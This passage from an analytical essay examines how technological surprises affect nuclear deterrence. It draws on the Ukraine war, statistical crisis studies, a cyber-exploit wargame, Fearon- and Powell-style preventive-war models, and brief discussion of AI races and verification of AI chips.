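*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a study from NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, reports that some analysts argue even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation may be enough. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, far better than anything achieved against the Scuds. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and two or three launchers survive on average. Even at 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying them all is only about 61%. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because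 one unexpected decoy or a few minutes' warning could save many launchers at once. The attacker could not rule this out beforehand.

These figures make a deliberate disarming attack look reckless, but fear of one could still weaken first-strike stability. If the threatened country's leaders think that only two or three of their 50 missiles would survive, they may disperse the missiles early in a crisis, give local commanders more authority, or prepare to launch on warning. Each step makes a disarming attack less likely to work and an accidental war more likely. Lieber and Press could therefore be right that accurate weapons make crises more dangerous, even if they are wrong about whether anyone would attempt such an attack.

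### Adaptation in Ukraine

Iraq had little chance to adapt to precision weapons in 1991, whereas Russia and Ukraine have had years to do so since Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022.

Western officials had high expectations of Russia's Kinzhal, an air-launched missile that flies at more than five times the speed of sound. Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* quotes General Mark Milley as saying that "there is no defense against hypersonic" weapons. Russia first used Kinzhals in March 2022, when Ukraine had nothing that could stop them. On 4 May 2023, a Ukrainian crew shot one down with an American Patriot system, using a type of interceptor that had entered service in the late 1990s.

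Ukraine has since reportedly intercepted about a quarter of the Kinzhals it tried to shoot down. By the end of 2024 it had also reportedly shot down slightly more than a third of Russia's Tsirkons, hypersonic cruise missiles that many analysts considered more capable. These figures come largely from Ukrainian reports, and even by these figures most of the missiles got through. Tracy argues that experience turned a supposedly revolutionary weapon into an ordinary one. Ukraine managed this within fourteen months because its allies already had a countermeasure to give it. A country facing a new weapon for which no countermeasure existed might have to wait years for one.

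Enemies have also adapted through electronic warfare. Russian jamming has made some of the satellite-guided shells and bombs that Ukraine received from the West much less accurate, as experts had feared at the time of GAO's report. Peacetime tests measure a weapon's accuracy before the enemy has had a chance to interfere, so the weapon can later lose much of its value even if it hasn't changed.

Attackers adapt too. Russia failed to win control of the air, so it fitted guidance kits and wings to ordinary bombs, which its aircraft could then release from beyond the reach of most Ukrainian defences. Germany had used guided glide bombs in the Second World War, but before 2022 analysts paid much less attention to such weapons than to hypersonic missiles. Tracy uses the case to argue that forecasters underestimate old technologies as well as overestimating new ones.

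American planners had begun to allow for such losses before the war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *re think the weapons mix* reported a 2015 forecast by two analysts at CSBA, a Washington defence research institute, that fewer than half of American guided weapons would reach their targets, even against an opponent with basic arms. Planners had usually assumed that almost all would arrive. If only half do, an attacker needs twice as many weapons for the same expected number of hits, and five per target for at least a 95% chance that one arrives. CSBA's *Beyond Precision* (2023) warns that the United States may never have enough munitions, flights or intelligence for an all-encompassing precision campaign against China.

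### From wars with weaker states to nuclear deterrence

Evidence from combat is useful for correcting claims about hardware. It shows that guided weapons destroy fixed, known targets far more efficiently than unguided ones, but are much less effective against targets that move, hide or interfere with the guidance. These findings should also apply to a war between nuclear powers, because decoys work the same way regardless of who uses them.

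Failure would have far worse consequences in an attempt to disarm a nuclear power than it had in the 1991 war. The coalition could search again for a launcher it had missed. It could also change tactics, as it did in the middle of the war when it began using small laser-guided bombs against individual tanks, with great success. A country trying to disarm a nuclear power would have one attempt and no time to learn from it. The deadliest Scud of the war killed 28 Americans in a barracks in Saudi Arabia, but with a nuclear warhead it could have destroyed much of a city.

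Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war could not show whether a leader under precision attack would use them before losing them. The evidence comes from such wars because governments are more willing to attack countries that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. The cases in which deterrence matters most are therefore the least likely to produce battle data.

Ukraine supplied one partial exception in June 2025, when it smuggled small drones into Russia on trucks and used them to damage or destroy long-range bombers at several air bases, including types that belong to Russia's nuclear forces. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the bombers were parked in the open, and the attack did not touch Russia's nuclear missiles or submarines. Russia lost aircraft that it could not easily replace, but it clearly could still retaliate.

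## Studies of many cases and wargames

Countries have used new weapons in war mainly against opponents that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. To learn how nuclear powers behave, researchers have compared dozens of past crises and asked volunteers to manage imaginary ones. Their work also provides evidence about whether the five episodes are typical.

### How representative the five episodes are

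The five episodes are famous because they caused an uproar, so as a sample they exaggerate how much trouble technological surprises usually cause. They exclude quiet surprises, such as the CIA's underestimates of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s. They also exclude false alarms, except those that influenced budgets or votes before anyone exposed them, as the missile gap did.

A fairer sample would be a list of weapons made before anyone knew which ones would matter. The CIA's 1989 review of its own forecasts came close to this. Most of the new Soviet weapons it covered arrived later than analysts had predicted, and only one came early, which suggests that delay is normal. But analysts could only list weapons they already expected, so this sample leaves out any weapon whose existence was a surprise.

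The absence of nuclear war is also only weak evidence that the risk was low. If each of the five shocks carried the same independent probability *p* of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all five would be (1 − *p*)⁵, which is 59% when *p* is 10% and 5% when *p* is 45%. A longer list narrows the range, but not by much. The best-known data set on nuclear crises covers about 20 of them, and with a 14% risk in each, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be 5%. Researchers have therefore focused on outcomes that vary from case to case, such as who backed down or whether a threat worked.

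### Technology or politics

If a war escalates after one side acquires a new weapon, the weapon may have tempted or frightened leaders who would otherwise have held back, or the leaders may have already wanted to escalate and looked for a weapon that would let them. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge tried to separate these explanations in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), using three Cold War cases. The cases concerned new nuclear weapons, precision targeting and the means to attack an enemy's command and control, according to Grauer's *Article Review 137* (2020). Talmadge concluded that technology was "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation".

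One of her cases is MC 48, the strategy that NATO adopted in 1954. It threatened massive nuclear retaliation when the technology for carrying out the threat was still rudimentary. According to South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, a discussion of her article, Western policymakers grew more cautious about escalation as the weapons improved and the strategy became feasible. They should have grown bolder if technology had been driving the threats.

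The case is good evidence that NATO's own weapons did not make it more likely to escalate, but weaker evidence that technology in general did not matter. One obvious reason for the growing caution was that the Soviet Union was also acquiring better nuclear weapons.

South Asian Voices applies the same reasoning to India and Pakistan. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent troops across the dividing line in Kashmir near Kargil. Both the operational plan and Pakistan's aims predated the tests, which suggests that the new weapons did not cause the operation. But the timing would also fit if nuclear weapons had made the old plan seem safer. The 2019 case is clearer, because the lack of better technology did not stop India from bombing a target inside Pakistan. It did so without the advanced Rafale fighters that its prime minister later wished it had had.

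According to the same discussion, Cold War cases probably do not fully fit South Asia. India and Pakistan are neighbours, their forces often clash along the border, and Pakistan is much weaker than India. New Indian air defences and missile submarines could therefore look to Pakistan like preparations for a first strike.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig also considers politics more important than technology, and argues that the effect of a new weapon depends on who gets it. In his view, an advantage for the United States and its allies would probably reinforce stability, because they want to preserve the existing order, whereas Russia or China might use an advantage to attack a neighbour. BDM's interviews with former Soviet officials showed that rivals may not accept that distinction.

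Talmadge studied escalation in wartime, while four of the five episodes mainly affected peacetime rivalry. Her explanation still fits some of what happened in them. Khrushchev wanted concessions over Berlin for political reasons, and the supposed Soviet lead in missiles gave him a more frightening way to demand them. Grauer also points out that Talmadge and her fellow contributors to a special journal issue mostly examined one technology at a time, although armed forces are likely to use several together, such as missile defences and counterforce weapons.

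### Nuclear superiority and who backs down

Technological surprises often matter because they seem to give one side a superior arsenal. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested whether nuclear superiority helps a country win a nuclear crisis. He treated a crisis as a contest in taking risks, in which each side lets the danger of nuclear war grow until one gives way. A country that expects to suffer less damage in a nuclear war can tolerate more danger, so it should win more often. In 52 observations of pairs of nuclear-armed countries in crises between 1946 and 2001, he found that the superior side was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional military strength.

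*Survivability not Superiority*, a draft replication by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), found serious problems with Kroenig's analysis. The 52 observations are 26 pairs of opponents, each entered once from each side. If the United States wins a crisis, the Soviet Union by definition does not, so the second entry adds little information. Kroenig tried to account for this by grouping the two entries, but an error in the data produced 17 groups instead of 26.

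The error affected the p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if superiority made no difference. Kroenig's figure was 0.003. Correcting the groups raised it to 0.039, and a calculation better suited to small samples raised it to 0.072, above the usual limit of 0.05. Higgins and colleagues made both corrections before changing any historical judgements. The corrections leave the estimated benefit of superiority the same size but make it much less certain.

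Some of the historical judgements are also doubtful. Kroenig's data include France as a nuclear power in the Berlin crisis of 1961, when it had tested a bomb but had no arsenal. They include Israel in 1967, although the CIA director said that May that there were no nuclear weapons in the area. They also count Able Archer in 1983 as a nuclear crisis, although Simon Miles has since argued that the danger was largely a myth. The result also loses its significance without Britain and France, which were American allies and hardly independent.

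Higgins and colleagues found that a secure second-strike capability predicted success more consistently than superiority did. This would fit Wohlstetter's argument that survival matters more than numbers, and a surprise that threatens a country's ability to retaliate would then matter more than one that only gives its rival more warheads. Their warning against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases applies to this finding too.

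Later researchers have not settled the question. Fanlo and Sukin reported in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023) that the link between superiority and victory weakens as the gap between the arsenals grows. They reason that a much weaker country usually avoids a crisis and stands firm only when its vital interests are at stake, and that it will then run great risks. In the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023), Sukin applies this argument to the American debate about China's nuclear expansion and questions whether a larger American arsenal would bring greater security.

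In *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, Suh found that a superior arsenal did not make nuclear-armed opponents less likely to start a crisis. This casts some doubt on the idea that weaker countries avoid crises, though they could still concede quietly when a stronger country makes a demand.

*The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan 2022) describes the statistical results as conflicting. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), one reason is that there are different kinds of crises. Researchers who pool them get results that depend on which cases they include and how they code them.

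A more basic problem is that Kroenig's data cover the arsenals countries had, while technological surprise depends on how those arsenals differed from what rivals expected. In 1959, for example, Americans were reacting to hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. Even a perfect estimate of the value of superiority would not show how governments behave when they discover, or wrongly believe, that the balance has suddenly changed.

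### Threats that demand a concession

Schelling distinguished deterrent threats, which are meant to keep a rival from doing something, from compellent threats, which are meant to make it give something up or change course. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that those from nuclear-armed countries were no more likely to succeed than those from other countries.

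Their explanation is that a military threat helps a country extract a concession if it could seize what it wants by force, or could punish a refusal with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, because a country that destroyed a disputed province would gain little from owning it, and any nuclear attack would do the attacker enormous political and military damage.

Kroenig (2013) objected in an online debate that their data set was new and untested. His own came largely from the International Crisis Behavior Project, whose data scholars had used for years. The objection is reasonable, but Higgins and colleagues point out that he had changed several of the project's verdicts on who won.

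Another objection is that nuclear weapons may influence a rival even when nobody mentions them, so a count of successful threats could miss part of their effect. Sechser and Fuhrmann considered this objection in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, and remained sceptical that nuclear weapons help countries extract concessions.

The hardest problem is that governments choose which confrontations to enter. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that the countries still involved once a crisis has escalated tend to have a similar combination of strength and commitment, because the others have dropped out. Suppose a superior country has 100 disputes with weaker ones. In 60, the weaker side gives way at once, so no crisis occurs. In the other 40, the weaker side cares enough to resist, and each side wins half. A researcher who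 studies only the 40 crises will find that superiority brings no advantage, although the superior country got its way in 80 of the 100 disputes.

Both studies tried to correct for this, but quiet concessions left few records. The null result on threats therefore casts doubt on whether crude nuclear blackmail works, but it doesn't rule out subtler influence.

### Arms races and attacks on nuclear programmes

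A surprise could also lead to war more slowly, through an arms race. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a comparison of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

Much of the pattern Wallace found came from the way he counted. He treated each pair of enemies as a separate case, and the two world wars each involved many countries, so a few large wars supplied most of his examples. Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 with different rules for counting disputes and measuring build-ups, and found that only a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war. Most wars had no such build-up before them. Susan Sample's later work suggests that arms races among major powers made disputes more dangerous before 1945, but that the connection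 largely disappeared afterwards.

Even where arms races and wars occur together, governments may have armed because they already expected to fight. The pattern after 1945 is consistent with nuclear deterrence making leaders more careful, but there were few major-power disputes, and many other things changed at the same time.

In a 2010 article, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied a more direct response, attacking another country's nuclear facilities. They compared cases from 1941 to 2000 in which governments attacked or seriously considered attacking with pairs of countries where neither happened. Governments were more likely to do either when they had recently fought the other country, when the two had very different foreign policies, and when the other country was highly autocratic. Like Talmadge's cases, this suggests that the same technical advance is much more dangerous between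 some countries than between others.

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before the first Chinese test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither attacked. The record of rejected plans is uneven, because historians can learn of one only if somebody wrote it down and the archive has opened. Several of the actual attacks took place during wars already under way, including the American bombing of Iraqi facilities in 1991.

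The targets of these attacks did not have nuclear weapons, and neither did Iran when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025. The cases are therefore a poor guide to whether a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop a new weapon. Such a rival could retaliate at once, which gives the attacker a far stronger reason for restraint.

### A wargame about a secret advantage

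In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame to create the kind of advantage that is hard to find in the historical record. They ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including military colleges, universities and an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an imaginary country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour.

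Each team randomly received one of four combinations of information. Some teams learned that they had an "exploit", a secret way to break into the neighbour's nuclear command system and disable its ability to launch, while others learned that the neighbour could do the same to them. A third group had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a fourth had neither. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms. Either attack would probably succeed, but nobody knew how long its effect would last.

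The teams then planned their response to two scenarios. In the first, the neighbour had stirred up an uprising and declared a border region its own. In the second, it had invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and was considering using them first.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
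| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, about 9% did (nine or ten teams), and all of them had the exploit. Since about half of all teams had it, the probability that nine out of nine would have it by chance is about 1 in 500. The difference between 21% and 11% is much less reliable because it amounts to about three teams.

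The teams with an advantage took greater risks than the vulnerable teams, which many researchers had predicted would be the dangerous ones because they might fire early for fear of losing control of their weapons. Among players on teams with only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario included counterforce, 39 intended to use a cyber attack, and 19 of those combined it with other means such as air strikes. Over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

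A technological surprise gives the side that has it a temporary advantage and a reason to use that advantage before it disappears. The history of the five episodes gives this less attention because it concentrates on the side that felt threatened. American officials may have felt a similar pressure in 1961, when they examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis, although Kennedy did not act on it.

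The vulnerable teams' restraint may not carry over to other weapons. Several players explained that they doubted their own missiles would launch, and a leader who thinks his weapons may already be useless has little reason to order a first strike. Silo missiles threatened by MIRVs still work until the attack arrives, so their owner has more reason to fire early.

Vulnerable teams also took precautions that could cause an accident. Some gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch or planned to make retaliation automatic. One team in the first scenario ordered local commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbour attacked the command system, even if the attack was not nuclear. Like launch on warning, such measures protect the ability to retaliate but leave less time or fewer people to catch a mistake.

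Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit extremely powerful, and acknowledge that such a weapon is unlikely unless a country has a highly centralised command system with few backups. Schneider (2026) develops this point, arguing that a central hub whose loss would disable the whole network gives an enemy a reason to attack deliberately, while a complicated network that mixes nuclear and other functions raises the risk of accidental or inadvertent use. If she is right, a country that builds a network with more routes and fewer hubs can reduce the value of a rival's surprise before knowing what it will be.

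### Players, respondents and real leaders

The players had nothing at stake, and their imaginary neighbour did not respond to their plans. Schneider and colleagues left out a live opponent to give every team the same situation and make the results comparable. The game can therefore show what teams intended to do, but not whether an aggressive plan would have frightened the other side into firing or backing down. Only 16% of the players described themselves as having nuclear expertise.

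Long discussions may still bring out behaviour that a questionnaire would miss. Schelling, who ran games for American officials in the 1960s, recalled that players came to think the crisis could be real. In the 2023 game, one player who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached" by his cabinet.

A separate experiment, *Evidence of the unthinkable*, compared a wargame with a survey to test whether nuclear weapons tailored to limited uses make escalation more likely. Having such weapons increased escalation in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the wargame. The experiment varied the weapons available, not a rival's sudden technical lead, so it bears on surprise only indirectly. Still, it gives a reason to distrust survey answers about nuclear crises when nobody has checked them by another method.

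Researchers accept these drawbacks because there has been no successful disarming strike to study. A contributor to a collection of memos from the Stanton Foundation (2022) argues that the conditions for one have never existed, and proposes experiments to find out whether the long habit of not using nuclear weapons would survive if those conditions arose. Introducing a discussion of Green's book in *Book Review Roundtable*, Mahnken observes that wars are also few and unlike one another, so researchers have to rely heavily on theory.

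Games and theory usually leave out the organisations that carry out a leader's orders. Another contributor to that discussion, the political scientist Scott Sagan, gives an example. In 1974 President Nixon's government directed that war plans include an option to spare Soviet cities. Military planners defined "city" so narrowly that an attack under this option would have destroyed all the cities anyway, and civilian officials did not find out until the 1980s.

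## Formal models of rapid shifts in military power

Formal models leave out even more than wargames do. They usually treat each country as a single calculating decision-maker, leaving out frightened cabinets and planners who misread their instructions. This simplification lets readers see exactly which assumptions lead to war. The models most relevant to technological surprise explain why a country might attack a rival that is growing stronger, even though a deal would leave both sides better off.

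### Why a rising state's promises carry little weight

War is destructive, so some division of the disputed benefit should nearly always suit both sides better than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the commitment problem as one reason governments fail to agree on such a division. Suppose a state is weak today but will be strong next year. To avoid war now, it offers its rival generous terms. Next year it will be able to demand better terms, and no court or police force can hold it to the old ones. The rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

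In Fearon's model, war can start even if neither government is greedy, irrational or mistaken. Both agree about who is stronger, now and later, and understand each other's motives. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. In his example, the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but it could have driven a harder bargain with the United States if it had controlled more of the world's oil.

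A rising state can compensate its rival for a slow shift in power by making concessions each year, but it cannot hand over enough in advance to offset a sudden one. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) generalizes this result, showing that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total available minus the sum of what the two sides could secure by fighting.

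### The condition for preventive war

Suppose two states dispute a benefit worth 1 a year, such as the revenue from a territory, and the winner of a war keeps all of it for good. Four quantities decide whether the declining state attacks:

- *p* is its chance of winning a war now;
- Δ is the fall in that chance by next year, after which it stays constant;
- δ is the weight it gives to next year's benefit compared with this year's;
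- *c* is the one-off cost of war, in years of the disputed benefit.

A benefit of 1 every year is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ). Fighting now is therefore worth *p*/(1 − δ) − *c*. If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole benefit, worth 1. Next year its threat to fight will be worth only (*p* − Δ)/(1 − δ) − *c*, and the rising state will offer it exactly that much. Attacking is the better choice if:

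*p*/(1 − δ) − *c* > 1 + δ[(*p* − Δ)/(1 − δ) − *c*]

This simplifies to:

δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 − *p* + *c*(1 − δ)

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting a year, and the right side is what it gains. The gain is the whole of that year's benefit instead of a chance *p* of winning it, plus the saving from delaying the cost of war.

If *p* = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and *c* = 1, the whole benefit is worth ten years' revenue, and fighting now is worth 5 − 1 = 4.

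| Fall in the chance of winning by next year | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.0 | 4.4 | Wait |
| 0.067 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Equal |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | Fight |

War benefits the declining state once its power falls by more than about 0.07 in a year. A fall of 0.2 in one year is therefore dangerous, but the same fall spread over ten years is 0.02 a year, which is small enough for the rising state to compensate its rival every year.

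Even in the last row, both states could do better than war. If the rising state could guarantee its rival 45% of the benefit forever, the deal would be worth 4.5 to the rival and 5.5 to the rising state, compared with 4 each from a war that harmed both equally. But both governments know that the rising state will be strong enough to demand 80% in the second year, so the rival cannot rely on such a guarantee.

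### What surviving retaliation does to the calculation

If the other side can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, *c* is much larger. With *c* = 50, the formula requires the declining state's chance of winning to fall by more than about 0.6. That chance is only 0.5 to begin with, so no shift is large enough.

The limit is much lower than 50. An even chance of winning the whole benefit is worth five years' revenue. If war costs four years' revenue or more, the declining state does at least as well by accepting the full benefit this year and nothing afterwards. The formula gives too high a limit because it is based on the assumption that the state's threat to fight will still be worth something next year.

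Since *c* is measured in years of the disputed benefit, the same destruction gives a lower *c* when more is at stake. A government that expects to lose its independence therefore has far more reason to risk retaliation than one that expects to lose a border province.

Much of the disagreement about AI and preventive war concerns this cost. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. An attacker would have only one chance at a disarming strike and could not rehearse it, and the threatened country could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle weapons into enemy cities. On this view, *c* stays high and attacking first makes no sense.

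*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes the opposite position on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that a government project to build it would probably provoke rivals to threaten or use force, partly because they might expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war. This amounts to claiming that *c* is low for a strike on a laboratory or data centre, even if it is enormous for a full nuclear exchange, though the attacker would be relying on its victim to keep the war limited too.

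The quantities in the formula are also matters of belief. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, points out that fear of a coming breakthrough could prompt an attack even if the breakthrough was impossible. Conversely, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. It predicts that this would change if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving at an explosive rate.

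### Patience, first strikes and what a war settles

The result is very sensitive to δ. With *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, a government with δ = 0.5, which gives next year half the weight of this year, never attacks. A government with δ = 0.99 attacks if it expects *p* to fall by only about 0.005, which is hard to believe of any real government.

This happens because, as Powell pointed out about a related model of Fearon's, very patient governments treat a one-off cost as negligible beside a benefit that lasts for ever. Powell instead assumed that war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the benefit. He also let the declining state make the offers, so that it keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war. If governments are very patient, that state then attacks only if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning. If war destroys 10% of the benefit, the fall must exceed 0.11. If war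 destroys more than a third, a state with an even chance of winning will not attack, however large the fall.

Powell found the same mechanism behind pre-emptive war. Suppose striking first raises a state's chance of winning by *f* and being struck first lowers it by *f*. A government that keeps negotiating gives its rival the opportunity to strike first, which is a sudden shift in power. No peaceful division is stable if 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *d* is the fraction of the disputed value that war destroys. This fits Acton's view that crisis instability and arms races are the same phenomenon on different timescales.

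Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks such advantages mainly narrow the range of deals both sides will accept, and that preventive motives have been more common in history.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the model simply assumes the winner takes everything for good, without explaining how fighting solves the commitment problem. That assumption is a serious weakness when the threat is a technology, because an attack can destroy a test site but leave the knowledge needed to rebuild it. A country that would gain only a few years' delay would have much less reason to go to war.

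### Limiting the new strength

Fearon argues that a rising state may benefit from giving up some of its future strength, since this can remove its rival's reason to attack. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences can be understood in this way. Each superpower gave up most of a weapon that might have weakened the other's ability to retaliate, and each could use satellites to check that the other was not building a large system.

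Promises about AI would be harder to check. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure rivals who feared that it would use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. For example, it could stake its reputation on a public promise not to do so. But they warn that a penalty that looks heavy today might be trivial to a country that had become far richer and stronger. The officials who made the promise might also leave office, or change their minds once they could break it safely.

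Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, or whether Washington would use it aggressively. Partial reassurance might be enough for such rivals. They also note that researchers disagree widely about the danger of preventive conflict, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues treat as likely and Zachary Burdette and colleagues treat as unlikely.

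Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, propose attaching a security processor to each advanced AI chip so that the chip's owner could prove how it had been used or block certain uses. If this worked, a government could make binding commitments without others having to trust it. The countries involved would first have to agree on a design, supervise the factories and track chips made without the processor. Inspectors might take apart one in every thousand finished chips, but a cheat who got a thousand altered chips past the factory would still have a 37% chance of escaping this check.

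### Hidden programmes

The models so far take the shift in power as given, as if it came from economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military programmes that a government chooses to start. If its rival can see the programme perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the government from starting it, and peace prevails. If the government can hide the programme, it may be tempted to finish the weapon and reveal it afterwards. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the United States justified by weapons programmes that Iraq turned out not to have.

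Extending the worked example with invented figures shows that suspicion can be enough to make attacking the better choice. With *c* = 1, suppose the declining state suspects a secret programme that would reduce its chance of winning by 0.2 next year. Attacking is the better choice if the programme is more than one-third likely to exist, because a one-third chance of losing 0.2 is as bad as a certain loss of 0.067.

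Suppose the state begins with a 50% suspicion, searches and finds nothing. If its search would have found a real programme 80% of the time, the suspicion drops to 17% and waiting is better. If the search would have found one only 40% of the time, it drops to about 38% and attacking is still better. American estimators faced this problem during the missile gap, until satellites had photographed most of the territory where Soviet missiles were likely to be.

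The effect of speed is disputed. In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger of an AI race is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage in effect replies that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. The formal models support Kreps more on openness than on speed. In Debs and Monteiro's model, openness helps because it lets rivals deter a programme before it is complete, but a very fast programme might leave them no time to do so.

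### When governments reveal a new weapon

A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, but an enemy who learns of it may find a way to defeat it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) recommend that before revealing a weapon, a state consider whether it has a substitute and how easily its rival could counter the weapon.

In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret to the Soviets, and the Americans took years to recover some of the ability. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States also had a programme in the early 1980s called Canopy Wing for disrupting Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses cheaply, so revealing the programme would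 have made it useless. The secret exploit in the 2023 wargame was the same type of weapon.

Washington made the opposite choice in 1983, when it released intercepted Soviet radio messages about the Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their procedures. In their longer study, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) conclude that peacetime rivals are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and the other side may be unable to counter it.

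Governments can also reveal part of a secret. The United States let Moscow know that American stealth aircraft worked but apparently gave it false details about how. The CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet counter-stealth system in 1988. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, agrees that a country can demonstrate what a weapon does and keep the technical data hidden. He adds that crews may use a weapon badly if complete secrecy prevents them from practising with it under realistic conditions.

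If AI helped rivals develop countermeasures faster, Green and Long's reasoning implies that states would have more reason to hide their weapons. More hidden weapons would give the suspicious governments in Debs and Monteiro's model more to worry about.

### Warning time and response time

In the bargaining models, the declining state can only fight or accept worse terms. In practice, it may also be able to build a countermeasure before the rival deploys its weapon. If responding takes longer than the rival takes to go from its first visible test to deployment, the declining state is exposed for the difference between the two periods.

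In the table, which uses invented figures, the leader normally needs six years for design, two for testing and four for deployment. The responder starts when it sees the first test, then needs three years for design and four for deployment.

| Case | Warning | Response | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 6 years | 7 years | 1 year |
| Both sides halve design time | 6 years | 5.5 years | None |
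| Only the leader halves design time | 6 years | 7 years | 1 year |
| Both sides halve every stage | 3 years | 3.5 years | 6 months |
| The leader replaces visible tests with simulation | 4 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| The leader alone quarters every stage | 1.5 years | 7 years | 5.5 years |

If the leader designs a weapon faster, the weapon arrives sooner, but the responder is not exposed for longer, because the leader does this design work before the first test. Faster design by the responder shortens the exposure. The most dangerous changes shorten or hide the period between the first test and deployment, especially if only the leader can make them.

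MIRVs fit this pattern. The first American test gave the Soviet Union less than two years' warning before the United States deployed them. The Soviet Union deployed its own about six years after that test, so it was behind for about four years. However, it could retaliate throughout, and its MIRVs were a matching weapon.

The model assumes that the responder waits for a test and then starts at once. Governments often hesitate, which lengthens the exposure, but they may also shorten it by acting on earlier intelligence or using a suitable project already under way. The US Navy saved about five years on Polaris by converting a half-built submarine, and the same saving in the table's first row would remove the exposure with four years to spare.

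### Why none of the five surprises led to preventive war

The severe damage expected from nuclear retaliation could explain why none of the five episodes led to preventive war. In some of them, the expected shift in power was also slow. SDI, for example, left Moscow many years to pursue arms control or develop countermeasures.

The missile gap is the most interesting test of the model, in which an attack is most tempting when a state is declining quickly and retaliation would be weak. In 1960 American leaders expected the Soviet force to grow from about ten ICBMs to well over a hundred within about a year. The real force was tiny, but they did not know this. Their overestimate made the American decline look rapid and also made an attack look costly, and the September 1961 estimate corrected both impressions at once. Soviet medium-range missiles could also have devastated Western Europe, whatever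 happened to the ICBMs.

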